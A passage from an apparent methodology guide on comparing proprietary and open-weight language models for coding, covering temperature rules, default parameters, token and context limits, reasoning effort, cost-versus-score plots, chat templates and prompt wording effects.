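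| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported, because the model always reasons | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not supported unless reasoning effort is "none" | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | Accepted when reasoning effort is "none" | Users' tests in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | Rejected unless it is 1 | Users' reports in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* |
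| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 | Rejected | Dai and Fan, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Accepted and ignored | Dai and Fan, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Applied | Dai and Fan, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Accepted and ignored | Dai and Fan, 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accepted, along with top-p, top-k and a seed | Google Cloud, December 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1 on DeepSeek's own API | Accepted and ignored | DeepSeek's documentation, quoted by Akimitsu, 2026 |

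Anthropic removed control over temperature partway through a model generation. Dai and Fan were able to run Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero, but every Anthropic release in their catalogue from Opus 4.7 onward either rejects the setting or ignores it. Researchers who repeat an old Claude comparison with a newer model may therefore be unable to use the original settings.

Rules like these go out of date within months. OpenAI released two more models in November 2026, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and researchers should check the rules for each new model rather than assume they match its predecessor's. Intermediary software also takes time to support new models. LiteLLM, which passes requests to many companies' models, needed an update to handle GPT-6 Astra, and its documentation told users to leave the temperature unset until they had installed it.

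### When one temperature suits only some models

Using the same temperature for every model can be a poor choice for an open-weight model, even when the software applies it correctly. In *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200*, Potanin (2026) had four open-weight models, including Kimi-K2.5, build a small app that counts kangaroo sightings. The models worked through aider, a program that lets a model edit code files. Aider sends temperature 0 by default, but Moonshot, the maker of Kimi-K2.5, recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95.

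At aider's default temperature of 0, Kimi-K2.5 stalled for minutes at a time with no visible output. Potanin first suspected a memory problem, because the model barely fit on the machine. After he switched to Moonshot's values, the 4-bit version produced 7.9 tokens per second and the 3-bit version produced 17.

Changing the settings fixed the problem, but the cause is less certain. Potanin believes the software was stuck choosing among improbable tokens, but taking the highest-scoring token is the simplest choice it can make. The model may instead have been repeating itself in hidden reasoning, which could look much the same to someone waiting for an answer. Potanin also changed temperature and top-p together, on one machine and with one tool. Still, the report is a good reason to check any tool's defaults before using it in a comparison.

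If a researcher ran Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.5 through OpenRouter at a configured temperature of 0, the gateway would discard the setting for GPT-5.5, which would run at OpenAI's default. Kimi-K2.5 would run at a temperature that its maker advises against, and if it stalled, each timeout would probably count as a failed task. The paper would describe the settings as identical, although the configured temperature had applied only to the open-weight model.

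Setting the temperature to 1.0 for every model would avoid this problem, but it would favour some open-weight models over others because their makers recommend different settings. The makers of Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 recommend 1.0, but according to Potanin, GLM-5.1's maker recommends 0.6, and Qwen3-Coder's recommends 0.7 with top-p at 0.8 and top-k at 20. In the four-token example, "len" has a probability of 80.7% under Qwen3-Coder's recommended settings and 66.5% under Kimi-K2.5's.

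Before these restrictions, researchers could look for compromise settings that suited all models. In *WebApp1K*, Cui (2024) tested models on writing small web applications that each had to pass two tests. He didn't know what defaults the various APIs applied, so he set the values himself. He tried all 121 combinations of 11 temperatures and 11 top-p values on 100 problems, with one attempt per problem, and settled on temperature 0.2 and top-p 0.8.

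| Model | Kind | Lowest score | Score at chosen settings | Highest score | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 81% | 88% | 90% | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proprietary | 82% | 85% | 86% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Proprietary | 59% | 65% | 69% | 10 |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 | Open-weight | 42% | 59% | 59% | 17 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open-weight | 19% | 31% | 34% | 15 |

Cui points out that the open models' scores varied more than the closed models' did, but much of the variation in the table could be chance. If a model passed every problem half the time, whatever the settings, the best and worst of 121 scores on 100 problems would still differ by about 25 points on average. The real noise was smaller, because a model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never. If settings do matter more for open-weight models, a badly chosen common value would lower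 their scores the most.

The open models' scores are also likely to be noisier. On the full benchmark of 1,000 problems, with ten attempts at each, Claude's pass@1 was 88.1% and its pass@10 was 88.6%, so it nearly always solved the same problems. DeepSeek's score rose from 70.0% at pass@1 to 82.7% at pass@10. A model whose results vary that much between attempts will show a wider range of scores across the grid even if the settings have no effect.

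The full benchmark also shows that a single score from the search is unreliable. At the chosen settings, Gemini led DeepSeek by six points on the 100 search problems, but DeepSeek led by two on the full set. Cui's results are therefore weak evidence about open-weight models in general, and all five models are now old. The results do show that a compromise was possible for these models, since each came within four points of its best score at the chosen values. The settings were not fully matched, however, because Cui fixed top-k at 40 wherever he could, but the GPT-4o API had no top-k setting.

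### What "default parameters" means

Many papers report only that they used default parameters, without giving the values or specifying whether they came from the model's maker, the host or a program in between. Someone who ran Kimi-K2.5 with aider's defaults would have used a temperature of 0, while someone who followed Moonshot's recommendation would have used 1.0.

Programs for running open-weight models have also had different defaults. In mid-2025, llama.cpp used a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.95 for every model. vLLM used the values in the settings file that came with the model, and a temperature of 1.0 if the file didn't specify one. Hugging Face's Transformers library always chose the most likely token unless that file or the user turned sampling on. Two teams could therefore run the same weights in different programs, both with default settings, and get different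 results.

A proprietary model's defaults can change from one release to the next. According to the table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, GPT-5.2 doesn't reason unless the request asks for it. OpenAI's *Model guidance* gives "medium" as the default effort for GPT-5.6. A team that replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.6 and changed nothing else would also turn reasoning on, which would account for part of any improvement. The default treatment of earlier reasoning changed too. GPT-5.6 can reuse its reasoning from all previous turns, whereas earlier models kept it only within the current turn. This could affect a coding agent that runs for dozens of turns.

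The phrase "default parameters" is most informative when reported with the host, the date and the client version. For open-weight models, researchers can also copy the actual values from the software. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, there is no temperature to copy, so it is accurate to say that the owner controls it.

### Comparing models when only reasoning effort can be set

When a proprietary model accepts a reasoning effort setting but no sampling settings, a researcher can't match its sampling settings to those of an open-weight model. The natural replacement is the recommended-settings rule, under which the proprietary model runs at a stated effort with no temperature in the request, and each open-weight model runs at the values its maker recommends.

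The researcher can then rerun the open-weight model at one lower and one higher temperature, on enough tasks to keep the noise small, to check whether its temperature affects the conclusion. If the proprietary model leads every time, the choice of temperature doesn't explain its lead. If the order changes, the paper should report all the results. Mahmud and colleagues did something similar when they reran their local models at recommended settings. The check covers only the open-weight model, because nobody outside the company can find out whether the proprietary model would do better at another temperature.

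Some models allow a closer match with reasoning turned off. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna imply that they accept a temperature setting at reasoning effort "none", so a researcher could run them at the same temperature as an open-weight model that is also not reasoning. Most people would leave reasoning on for a hard bug, however, so this test makes more sense for quick jobs like labelling issue reports.

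Scores aren't necessarily less stable when researchers can't set the temperature. Dai and Fan repeated their counting test five times on nine models that offered no temperature control. The length at which each model began to fail had a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6% of its score. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran at temperature zero, the figure was 7.2%. This comparison uses one control model and one unusual task, but it suggests that researchers need not exclude models without temperature control on grounds of noise.

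Where an API accepts a temperature, a researcher can test whether the host applies it by requesting a few hundred words at the highest temperature allowed, with top-p at 1. On a scale that goes up to 2, the output will usually become incoherent if the host applies the setting, because the model repeatedly samples improbable tokens. Fluent text suggests that the host did not apply it. Akimitsu's request to OpenRouter at temperature 1.5 raised no error, but the answer was only six tokens long, too short for this test.

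Reasoning effort also needs checking. When APIYI requested "max" effort from GPT-6 Astra, the response was labelled "xhigh" each time. On the route through OpenAI, the "max" requests used between 278 and 379 reasoning tokens, compared with 246 at "xhigh", so the higher level was probably applied despite the label. On the unofficial route, the two levels showed no difference. These figures are rough, with only three requests per route, but they show why researchers should record the number of reasoning tokens as well as the effort requested. They also need that number to treat effort as a budget, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) found that few of 628 studies on improving generated code had matched the computation used.

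## Token limits, reasoning effort and cost

A limit of 4,096 tokens can be enough for one model but too low for another, especially if the second uses most of its tokens on reasoning. A model that reaches the limit can fail a task it could otherwise have solved. Equal limits on calls, time or dollars cause similar problems because models do different amounts of work per call, minute or dollar.

### What one token limit allows

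The tokenizers of current models still differ. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, gave six models the same 100 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest tasks. The problems came to 66,100 input tokens for the two GPT-5.6 models, 75,300 for the two Qwen3.8 models and 89,900 for Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5's total is 36% higher than that of the GPT-5.6 models, but the totals include retries, which may account for some of the gap. Contest problems are also mostly English prose, so the ratio could differ for code.

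A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the token limit may or may not cover that reasoning. Gao and colleagues ran a vLLM server on which one limit covered both the reasoning and the answer. Other setups limit reasoning separately. In the study of coding agents, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 could each use up to 6,000 tokens for reasoning.

Gao and colleagues reached five further models through OpenRouter, where some of the hosting companies cut replies off below the requested token limit. Epoch AI, a research group, has also listed hosts that do this.

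Suppose a task needs a 120-line program, and every request sets a limit of 4,096 tokens. Model A uses 10 tokens per line and does not reason. Model B reasons for 3,000 tokens first, then uses 12 tokens per line.

| Case | Tokens left for the answer | Lines that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4,096 | 409 |
| Model B, limit excludes reasoning | 4,096 | 341 |
| Model B, limit includes reasoning | 1,096 | 91 |
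| Model B, limit includes reasoning and the host stops at 3,500 | 500 | 41 |

Model A finishes the program well within the token limit. Model B needs 4,440 tokens in total, so if the limit includes reasoning, its program breaks off after line 91 and fails the tests, even if those lines are correct. B's tokenizer reduces the number of lines that fit within the limit by 68, and its reasoning reduces it by another 250.

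### How truncation turns into failure

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by changing only the token limit for the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. With reasoning mode off, the model scored 51.6% at a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 59.2% of its replies. It scored 92.0% at 512 tokens and 93.2% at 1,024, where the limit cut off 0.2% of replies.

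Verma also found that, on 512 of the problems, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 answers and made no correct answer wrong. Raising it again to 4,096 changed only seven answers across all 1,319 problems. None of the seven went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. The average reply grew only from 290 to 293 tokens, so a generous limit adds very little cost when a model stops by itself.

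With reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all its tokens on reasoning and wrote no final answers. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the scoring script found the right number somewhere in the reasoning.

A limit of 1,024 tokens may be enough for school mathematics, which needs short answers, but it is not safe for code. Gao and colleagues allowed 128,000 tokens per reply, and Qwen3.8-27B still reached the limit in 150 of 500 attempts. GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna never reached it in 500 attempts each.

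To measure how the token limit affected Qwen3.8-27B's score, the researchers let the model write up to 250,000 tokens, then rescored the same replies as if each had been cut off at 128,000. Rescoring is a fair substitute for a second run because the model has no access to the limit and so cannot adjust to it. The higher limit raised its score by 3.2 points, to 70.0%. Both scores come from the same replies, so chance differences between runs cannot explain the gain. Terra's lead over Qwen3.8-27B shrank from 14.0 points to 10.8, so the lower limit accounted for less than a quarter of the original lead.

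Even with the larger limit of 250,000 tokens, the server cut off 124 of the 500 replies. In eight of these, the model had become stuck without writing any code, and in one of the eight it repeated the same sentence 7,743 times. In many others, it had written a complete solution and then kept rechecking it. A truncated reply may therefore still be correct, and its score depends on whether the scoring script looks for code in unfinished replies.

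Models also differ in how well they perform when tokens are limited. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens each of four models normally used on competition mathematics, then limited each model to a percentage of its own usual number (*Broken Chains*). At 30%, Grok 4.1 still solved 80% to 90% of the problems, depending on the style of reasoning the prompt asked for, while GPT-5.1 solved 10% to 27%. At 50%, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% with its reasoning cut short but 53% when the prompt told it to answer directly. The percentages appear to be based on 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large. They suggest that even a proportional cut can favour one model over another. Whether the same happens on coding tasks is unknown.

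### Detecting a truncated reply

In the API format that OpenAI popularised, each reply comes with a finish reason, which is "stop" if the model ended normally and "length" if it reached the token limit. Researchers should save the finish reason and the number of output tokens with every reply. If the finish reason is "length" but the token count is well below the requested limit, the host probably applied a lower limit. A reply that ends without a finish reason may come from a dropped connection, so it makes sense to retry it rather than score it.

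The code also separates truncation from other failures that a scoring script would record the same way. Claude Fable 5 returned no program in 9 of its 500 attempts. Six of those were safety refusals, which a higher token limit would not have prevented.

Verma recommends reporting the token limit, the actual reply lengths, the share of replies that reached the limit and the conditions that made the software stop. To choose a limit, a researcher can raise it on a separate set of tasks until few replies are cut off and the score stops rising. The researcher has to do this for each model, and can then give all of them the highest limit that any one needs. If one model still reaches that limit often, as Qwen3.8-27B did, the paper should report its truncation rate next to its score.

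### Input limits

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can handle at once. The prompt and the reply usually share this window. Qwen3.8-27B has a window of 262,144 tokens, so the 250,000-token limit in Gao and colleagues' test was close to the longest reply the model could give.

The same model can have a smaller context window on some hosts than on others. Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Two days later, the price comparison page *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed a window of 1.05 million tokens on Amazon's own service and 262,000 on Featherless, another host. A prompt of 300,000 tokens would fit on Amazon's service but not on Featherless.

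Whoever starts a local server sets its context window, or the software applies a default. Either value may be far below the model's maximum, because a smaller window saves memory. When a prompt is too long, some programs return an error. Others drop part of the prompt without any warning in the reply.

Suppose a vulnerability detection test includes a C file of 20,000 tokens, and the local server has a window of 8,192. The file declares a 64-byte buffer near the top and copies a user's name into it near the end. If the server keeps only the end of the file, the model receives the copy operation but not the buffer's size, and may label the code safe. A proprietary model with a larger window receives the whole file and finds the bug. The local model's reply has a normal finish reason, so the check for truncated output does not detect that the input was truncated.

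A researcher can check whether a prompt was truncated by counting its tokens with the model's own tokenizer and comparing the result with the input count that the server reports. Another way is to put a made-up word on the first line of a long prompt and ask the model to repeat it. Setting the context window explicitly is also safer than relying on the default, which can change between software versions.

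A small context window can also shorten replies. If the window is 8,192 tokens and the prompt takes up 7,000, at most 1,192 remain for the answer, even if the request allows 4,096.

### Why "high" effort is not a common unit

Each company chooses its own names for levels of reasoning effort, and the same name can mean different things even within one company. Gao and colleagues report that "high" is the default for Claude Fable 5, while Kadam gives "medium" as the default for Claude Opus 5.5. "High" is not necessarily the top setting either. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, lists Claude Opus 5 separately at max, xhigh and high effort in *Claude Opus 5 vs Nova 2.0 Lite*.

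Gao and colleagues could not match reasoning effort, because no two of the providers offered the same control over it. They ran the GPT-5.6 models at OpenAI's default and Fable 5 at "high". Qwen3.8-27B had no reasoning budget apart from the token limit. The amounts that the models wrote were very different:

| Model | Kind | Output tokens per problem | Cost of 100 problems | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
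| GPT-5.6-Terra | Proprietary | 2,700 | $3.41 | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Proprietary | 3,300 | $0.41 | 70.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Proprietary | 12,000 | $61.11 | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open-weight | 28,600 | $3.46 | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Open-weight | 57,800 | $2.73 | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open-weight | 74,200 | $18.95 | 66.8% |

The figures in the table are averages over five runs with one call per problem, and the token counts include retries. A shared limit of 20,000 tokens would be above the average for every proprietary model and below the average for every open-weight one, so it would mostly cut off the open-weight models even though it applied equally to all models.

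The table also doesn't show how well Terra would score at a higher effort setting. Fable 5 scored 9.6 points higher but wrote more than four times as much, and Terra might have closed some of the gap with more effort. Testing this would require running each model at several effort levels and recording the tokens used at each. Researchers can't always turn reasoning off for every model. Kadam notes that Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons, and had to use its low setting instead.

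### Matching by tokens, calls, time or money

Researchers who follow the equal-budget rule have to choose a unit, and each one has its own drawbacks.

Of the four, tokens are the closest to the amount of work a model does, but researchers cannot always see how they were used. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran Ergo on Amazon's service and paid for 4,749 output tokens in one step that returned about 300 tokens of text. The rest was hidden reasoning, which anyone who runs the downloaded weights can read. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic bills reasoning as part of the output without a separate count, so a researcher can match total output but not reasoning alone. A token also takes far more computation in a large model than in a small one.

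Kadam re-tested techniques for improving the quality of generated code, using the number of model calls as the budget because calls are easy to count. The main baseline was best-of-n, which asks a model for n solutions, discards any that fail the visible tests and keeps the one with the fewest serious warnings from automated code checkers. With a budget of four calls, Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own code, produced 0.9 to 4.1 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than a single answer did, across four models. But it produced 4.2 to 5.4 more than best-of-n did with the same budget.

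Best-of-n has an advantage on that measure because it selects for few warnings. Kadam therefore added four measures that are not used in the selection: code complexity, readability scores from another model and two security tests. On these, best-of-n matched or beat each of five techniques, including Self-Refine, in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. In a larger test on Gemma 4 31B, 51 of 66 published techniques improved on a single answer, but only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, and that result could be due to chance.

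With equal call budgets, Kadam's iterative techniques, including Self-Refine, often stopped early and used only about 60% of their calls on average, so best-of-n made more attempts. Calls also vary in length. The results are therefore good evidence that extra calls explain much of the benefit reported for these techniques, but weaker evidence that best-of-n is better for the same amount of computation.

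Extra calls can also change the gap between proprietary and open-weight models. In BaxBench, one of the two security tests, a model writes the server side of a web application, which passes only if it works and withstands attacks. With one call each, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.5% and Gemma 4 31B scored 33.0%, a gap of 25.6 points. With four calls each, the gap was 20.4 points. It would have been 18.4 points if Kadam had given Gemma four calls and Opus only one.

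Users care about response time, but it depends heavily on the host. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports Amazon's figures of more than 400 output tokens per second for Ergo on its standard service and 2,200 in a preview on special chips. With the same weights, Ergo could therefore produce about 24,000 tokens in a minute on the standard service and 132,000 in the preview. Comparing models under a time limit thus measures the model and hardware together, which is useful to a buyer choosing between two services but not to a researcher interested in the models themselves.

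Money combines the number of tokens with their price:

cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

A model with a lower price per token can cost more to use. Qwen3.8-27B costs $2.55 per million output tokens and GPT-5.6-Terra costs $12, but the same 100 problems cost $18.95 with Qwen and $3.41 with Terra because Qwen wrote 27 times as many tokens.

The cost of using an open-weight model depends on who runs it. Gao and colleagues ran both Qwen models on their own server but calculated the cost from OpenRouter's prices. A company with its own graphics cards would pay for hardware and electricity instead, and its cost per task would depend on how busy it kept the cards.

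### Drawing score against cost

A single ranking hides these differences, so it helps to plot score against cost. Each combination of model and settings is one point with an error bar. Cost should be the average per task, including reasoning, retries and failed attempts. A logarithmic cost axis works best because costs can vary enormously. In the table above, the most expensive model cost about 150 times as much as the cheapest. Lines joining one model's points at different effort levels can show whether more effort is worth the added cost.

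A model is a poor choice if another model costs less and scores higher. In Gao and colleagues' data, this rules out Terra, since Qwen3.8-Flash-Next cost less and scored 3.4 points more. It also rules out Qwen3.8-27B. The remaining four models form a frontier of rising cost and score, from Luna through Flash-Next and DeepSeek to Fable 5. Fable 5's place on the frontier is doubtful, because it scored only two points more than DeepSeek at about 18 times the cost, and their margins of error overlap.

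Giving a cheap model more calls can move the frontier. Gao and colleagues also tested a scaffold that splits each problem among several calls to the same model. With it, Flash-Next solved 93.0% of the problems for $5.76. That is within the margin of error of Fable 5's 90.4%, at less than a tenth of the cost. They did not test Fable 5 with the scaffold because of the expense, so the chart does not show how much it would have improved.

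Prices change often, so a paper should publish its token counts as well as its costs. Readers can then recalculate the costs at current prices.

### Amazon's comparison of Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5

When Amazon (2026) released Ergo, it reported results on AI SWE, a private set of software tasks from its own businesses. Ergo solved 65.4% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus 5.5. Amazon puts Ergo's average cost at $1.41 per task, which would make Opus 5.5's about $14.

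On those figures, each solved task cost about $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus 5.5. These amounts exclude the cost of dealing with failures. Ergo cost about $12.70 less per attempted task but failed about 20 more tasks in every 100. Opus 5.5 would therefore be cheaper overall if each failure cost a company more than about $64, which may be less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time.

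A company with reliable tests could try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus 5.5. This would solve at least as many tasks as using Opus 5.5 alone, at less than half the cost, averaging about $6.30 per task.

The tenfold difference may not hold for other work. Opus 5.5's list prices on Amazon's service are four times Ergo's for input and about seven times for output, so the rest of the gap must come from how many tokens each model used or from separate charges for cached text. Bien ran both models once on an agent that prepares web pages for podcast episodes. Opus 5.5 cost $1.04 and Ergo between $0.21 and $0.35, so Opus 5.5 was three to five times as expensive. Ergo used 23% more output tokens and produced 20 verified links, compared with 32 from Opus 5.5.

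The difference in scores may not hold either. On DeepSWE, a public set of 113 repository tasks, Amazon reports 74.2% for Ergo and 71.3% for Opus 5.5, a lead of about three tasks. Kadam measured 75.2% for Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE with a different setup, so the two models are probably about level. A buyer who looked only at DeepSWE would choose Ergo for its lower price, but on AI SWE the choice depends on how much a failure costs. Both models have had less exposure to AI SWE, since Amazon kept its tasks out of Ergo's training data, but nobody outside Amazon can rerun the test.

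## Prompt wording, chat templates and answer extraction

Two models given the same prompt can still process different input. The task text describes the job, such as writing a function, and a developer may add a system message that gives the model a role and general rules. Researchers can keep both texts identical across models, but each model needs its own chat template to combine them.

### One request in two formats

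The table describes what two open-weight models receive when the request is "Write a Python function that returns the largest number in a list." It is based on the templates shown in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* and *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026).

| Part of the input | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | A special start marker, the word "user" and a line break | The word "User" and a colon |
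| Request | The sentence above | The sentence above |
| After the request | A special end marker and a line break | A blank line |
| Cue to answer | The start marker, the word "assistant", a line break and an empty pair of thinking markers | The word "Assistant" and a colon |

A model learns the meaning of markers like Qwen3's during training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a new set for two recent models. In the smaller one, the numbers that represent each marker stayed random until a later training stage. A model from another family has had no such training, and its tokenizer would probably split the markers into ordinary pieces of text.

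*Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) warns that copying an already formatted prompt from one model family to another can obscure where one speaker stops and the next starts, duplicate the end marker, or make a cut-off reply look complete. Its solution is to store the conversation as a plain list of messages and let each model's template format it. The same approach works for comparing models.

API hosts normally apply the chat template themselves, but it may be optional when researchers run a model on their own machine. The documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a program for running benchmarks, describes a setting that turns the template on and removes the space the program otherwise puts before the answer. A researcher who forgets this setting would handicap only the local models.

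### System messages

Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, tested four open-weight models on CoderEval, a set of 230 Java and 230 Python functions from real projects. They wrote five system messages, each adding a rule to the one before. These are the Java scores of two models at temperature zero, without worked examples:

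| System message | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Role of a skilled code generator | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| Plus: follow the function signature | 42.2% | 37.4% |
| Plus: handle invalid input | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Plus: reason privately first | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Plus: cover edge cases | 40.0% | 39.6% |

GPT-OSS-20B led under three of the messages and Qwen under two. The largest lead was 11 problems, so chance could explain much of the change in which model led. The significance tests compared each message with the shortest one, rather than the two models with each other. Only one of these differences was statistically significant for these two models. In Python, none was significant.

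The system message mattered far more once the prompt included three fixed worked examples. With the shortest message, adding the examples cut Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's Java score from 37.4% to 7.0%. When the message also included the rules on signatures and invalid input, the model scored 29.6% with the examples. The 1.5-billion-weight version scored 29.6% with the examples and the shortest message, so a study that used only that prompt would have ranked it far above the 32-billion version. The examples probably changed the form of the larger model's answers, or what it treated as the task, rather than destroying its programming ability.

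### How much the task text matters

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) changed the task text. They tested eight open-weight models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on HumanEval and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. One altered version of each problem used vaguer words and names, another left out a requirement, and a third added typos and formatting noise.

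| HumanEval prompt | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Average change, all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 95.7% | 85.4% | |
| Vaguer words | 89.0% | 89.0% | 84.1% | −7.1 points |
| One requirement missing | 86.6% | 86.0% | 73.2% | −11.8 points |
| Typing errors and noise | 93.3% | 95.7% | 86.6% | −1.5 points |

Both proprietary models beat every open-weight model on every version of both benchmarks, but the size of the gap varied widely. On HumanEval, GPT-5 mini's lead over Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the best open-weight model, ranged from 4.9 to 13.4 points. Models with close scores also changed order. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 mini led Claude by 1.4 points on the original problems but trailed it by 1.1 points when a requirement was missing.

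The average changes on LiveCodeBench were all below one point. Its problems repeat much of the same information in the description, the constraints and the examples, whereas a HumanEval problem has one short description. GPT-5 mini's LiveCodeBench score stayed at 52.5% with vaguer wording, even though it failed 62 problems that it had solved before and solved 62 that it had failed. Some of those results might have changed anyway on a second run of the original prompt, which the study did not include.

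The missing-requirement results are a poor measure of sensitivity to wording, because a model cannot be expected to meet a requirement it never received. GPT-5 mini wrote the altered prompts, and the researchers refined the instructions until Qwen2.5-Coder-32B approved enough of the results, although both models were also being tested. Qwen lost only 1.3 points when the wording was vaguer, the least of any model, but this may be a coincidence. The paper reports a temperature of 0 for every model, but users report that GPT-5 mini accepts only 1.

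### Prompting techniques across model versions

*The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2024) tested 32 combinations of prompting techniques. GPT-4o's score ranged from 47.1% to 57.5% across these combinations, and including the function's signature helped most. Without the signature, a model has to guess the order in which the tests will supply the arguments.

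*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) repeated part of that work to test whether techniques remain useful in newer models. It compared three pairs of models: GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o, Qwen2 with Qwen2.5, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-Large. Each model attempted 195 Python tasks three times with each of five prompts.

With a plain request, GPT-4o scored 42.4%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 41.9% and the open-weight Mistral-Large 40.7%. With two examples of inputs and outputs added to the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo led at 46.2%, followed by Mistral-Large at 45.5% and GPT-4o at 43.6%. The differences amount to a handful of tasks, and Rudyk and colleagues did not test them for significance. When instructed to think step by step, Mistral-7B solved about seven more tasks, while Mistral-Large solved three fewer.

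Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effects of prompting techniques change differently from older to newer models in each family. This is plausible, but comparing Mistral-7B with Mistral-Large provides weak evidence because Mistral-Large has about 17 times as many weights. They also added instruction markers by hand to Mistral-7B's prompts and sent the prompts through OpenRouter. If the host also applied the chat template, the model received the markers twice.

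Their GPT-4o results show the risk of relying on any one setup. On the same 195 tasks, GPT-4o scored lower than it had for Khojah and colleagues, by 5.4 points with the plain request and 8.0 points with examples. Both differences are larger than the effect of any prompting technique on GPT-4o in the newer study. The 1,024-token limit, the gateway or a change to GPT-4o itself could have caused them.

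### Gains from added context

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL4SE*, measured how much added context, mostly worked examples, helped five models on four tasks. The paper calls DeepSeek-V3 closed-source, apparently because the researchers used it through an API, but its weights are public. The largest change in ranking came in code review, where the models had to predict whether a project would accept a proposed change. The added examples included the full discussions that led to earlier decisions. The F1 scores of four of the models were:

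| Model | Kind | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open-weight | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open-weight | 70.5% | 81.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Proprietary | 67.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | Proprietary | 56.4% | 79.2% |

Qwen3-Max trailed GPT-OSS-120B by 20 points without examples and led it by 1.3 with five. GPT-OSS-120B's lead without examples is less impressive than it looks because the model answered "accept" almost every time, correctly rejecting only about 13% of the changes that projects had turned down. Projects had accepted 1,191 of the 1,916 changes, so a program that always answered "accept" would have an F1 of 76.7%.

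In code generation, Claude 3.5 Haiku trailed Qwen-Coder-Plus, another proprietary model, by 3.3 points with no examples in the prompt. It led by 4.9 points with one example and stayed ahead with up to five. DeepSeek-V3 passed Qwen3-Max with one example but fell behind again with two, so that change in ranking may be noise.

Examples without explanations raised Claude's score by 11.3 points, and adding explanations of the reasoning raised it by only another 3.3. Examples show a model how to format its answer as well as how to solve the problem, so some of the first gain may have come from better formatting.

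### Is a shared prompt neutral?

The argument for a shared prompt is that the prompt is part of the task. All the models get the same information, and if ordinary phrasing makes a model perform worse, users will run into the same problem. The objection is that a prompt refined on one model favours that model.

A rough calculation shows how large the bias could be. Suppose a researcher tries k wordings on model A and keeps the best. If σ is the standard deviation of A's score across wordings, A gains m_k × σ on average, where m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. Model B, with the same σ, gains only ρ times as much, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' responses to wording. A's unearned advantage is therefore

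bias = (1 − ρ) × m_k × σ

For five wordings, m_k is 1.16. Cheng and Mastropaolo's Java scores for prompts without examples suggest a σ of about 2 points for the larger models. The bias is then 2.3 points if ρ is zero and 1.2 if ρ is 0.5. Either value is far too small to explain GPT-5 mini's 20-point lead over Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on LiveCodeBench, but could determine whether GPT-5 mini or Claude ranks higher.

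The simplest remedy is to write several paraphrases of the prompt, run every model on all of them, and report each model's average and range. Each paraphrase has to keep every requirement of the task, and ideally the researcher fixes the set before testing any model. Including constraints and examples in the task text should also reduce the problem, judging by the LiveCodeBench results. Tuning a prompt for each model with equal effort is better for a team that would tune its prompts in practice, but it takes more work.

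Using any format other than the vendor's chat template is a mistake. Following each vendor's advice on prompt wording is harder to defend as a general rule, because it favours companies that publish good guides, and the advice may no longer suit their newer models.

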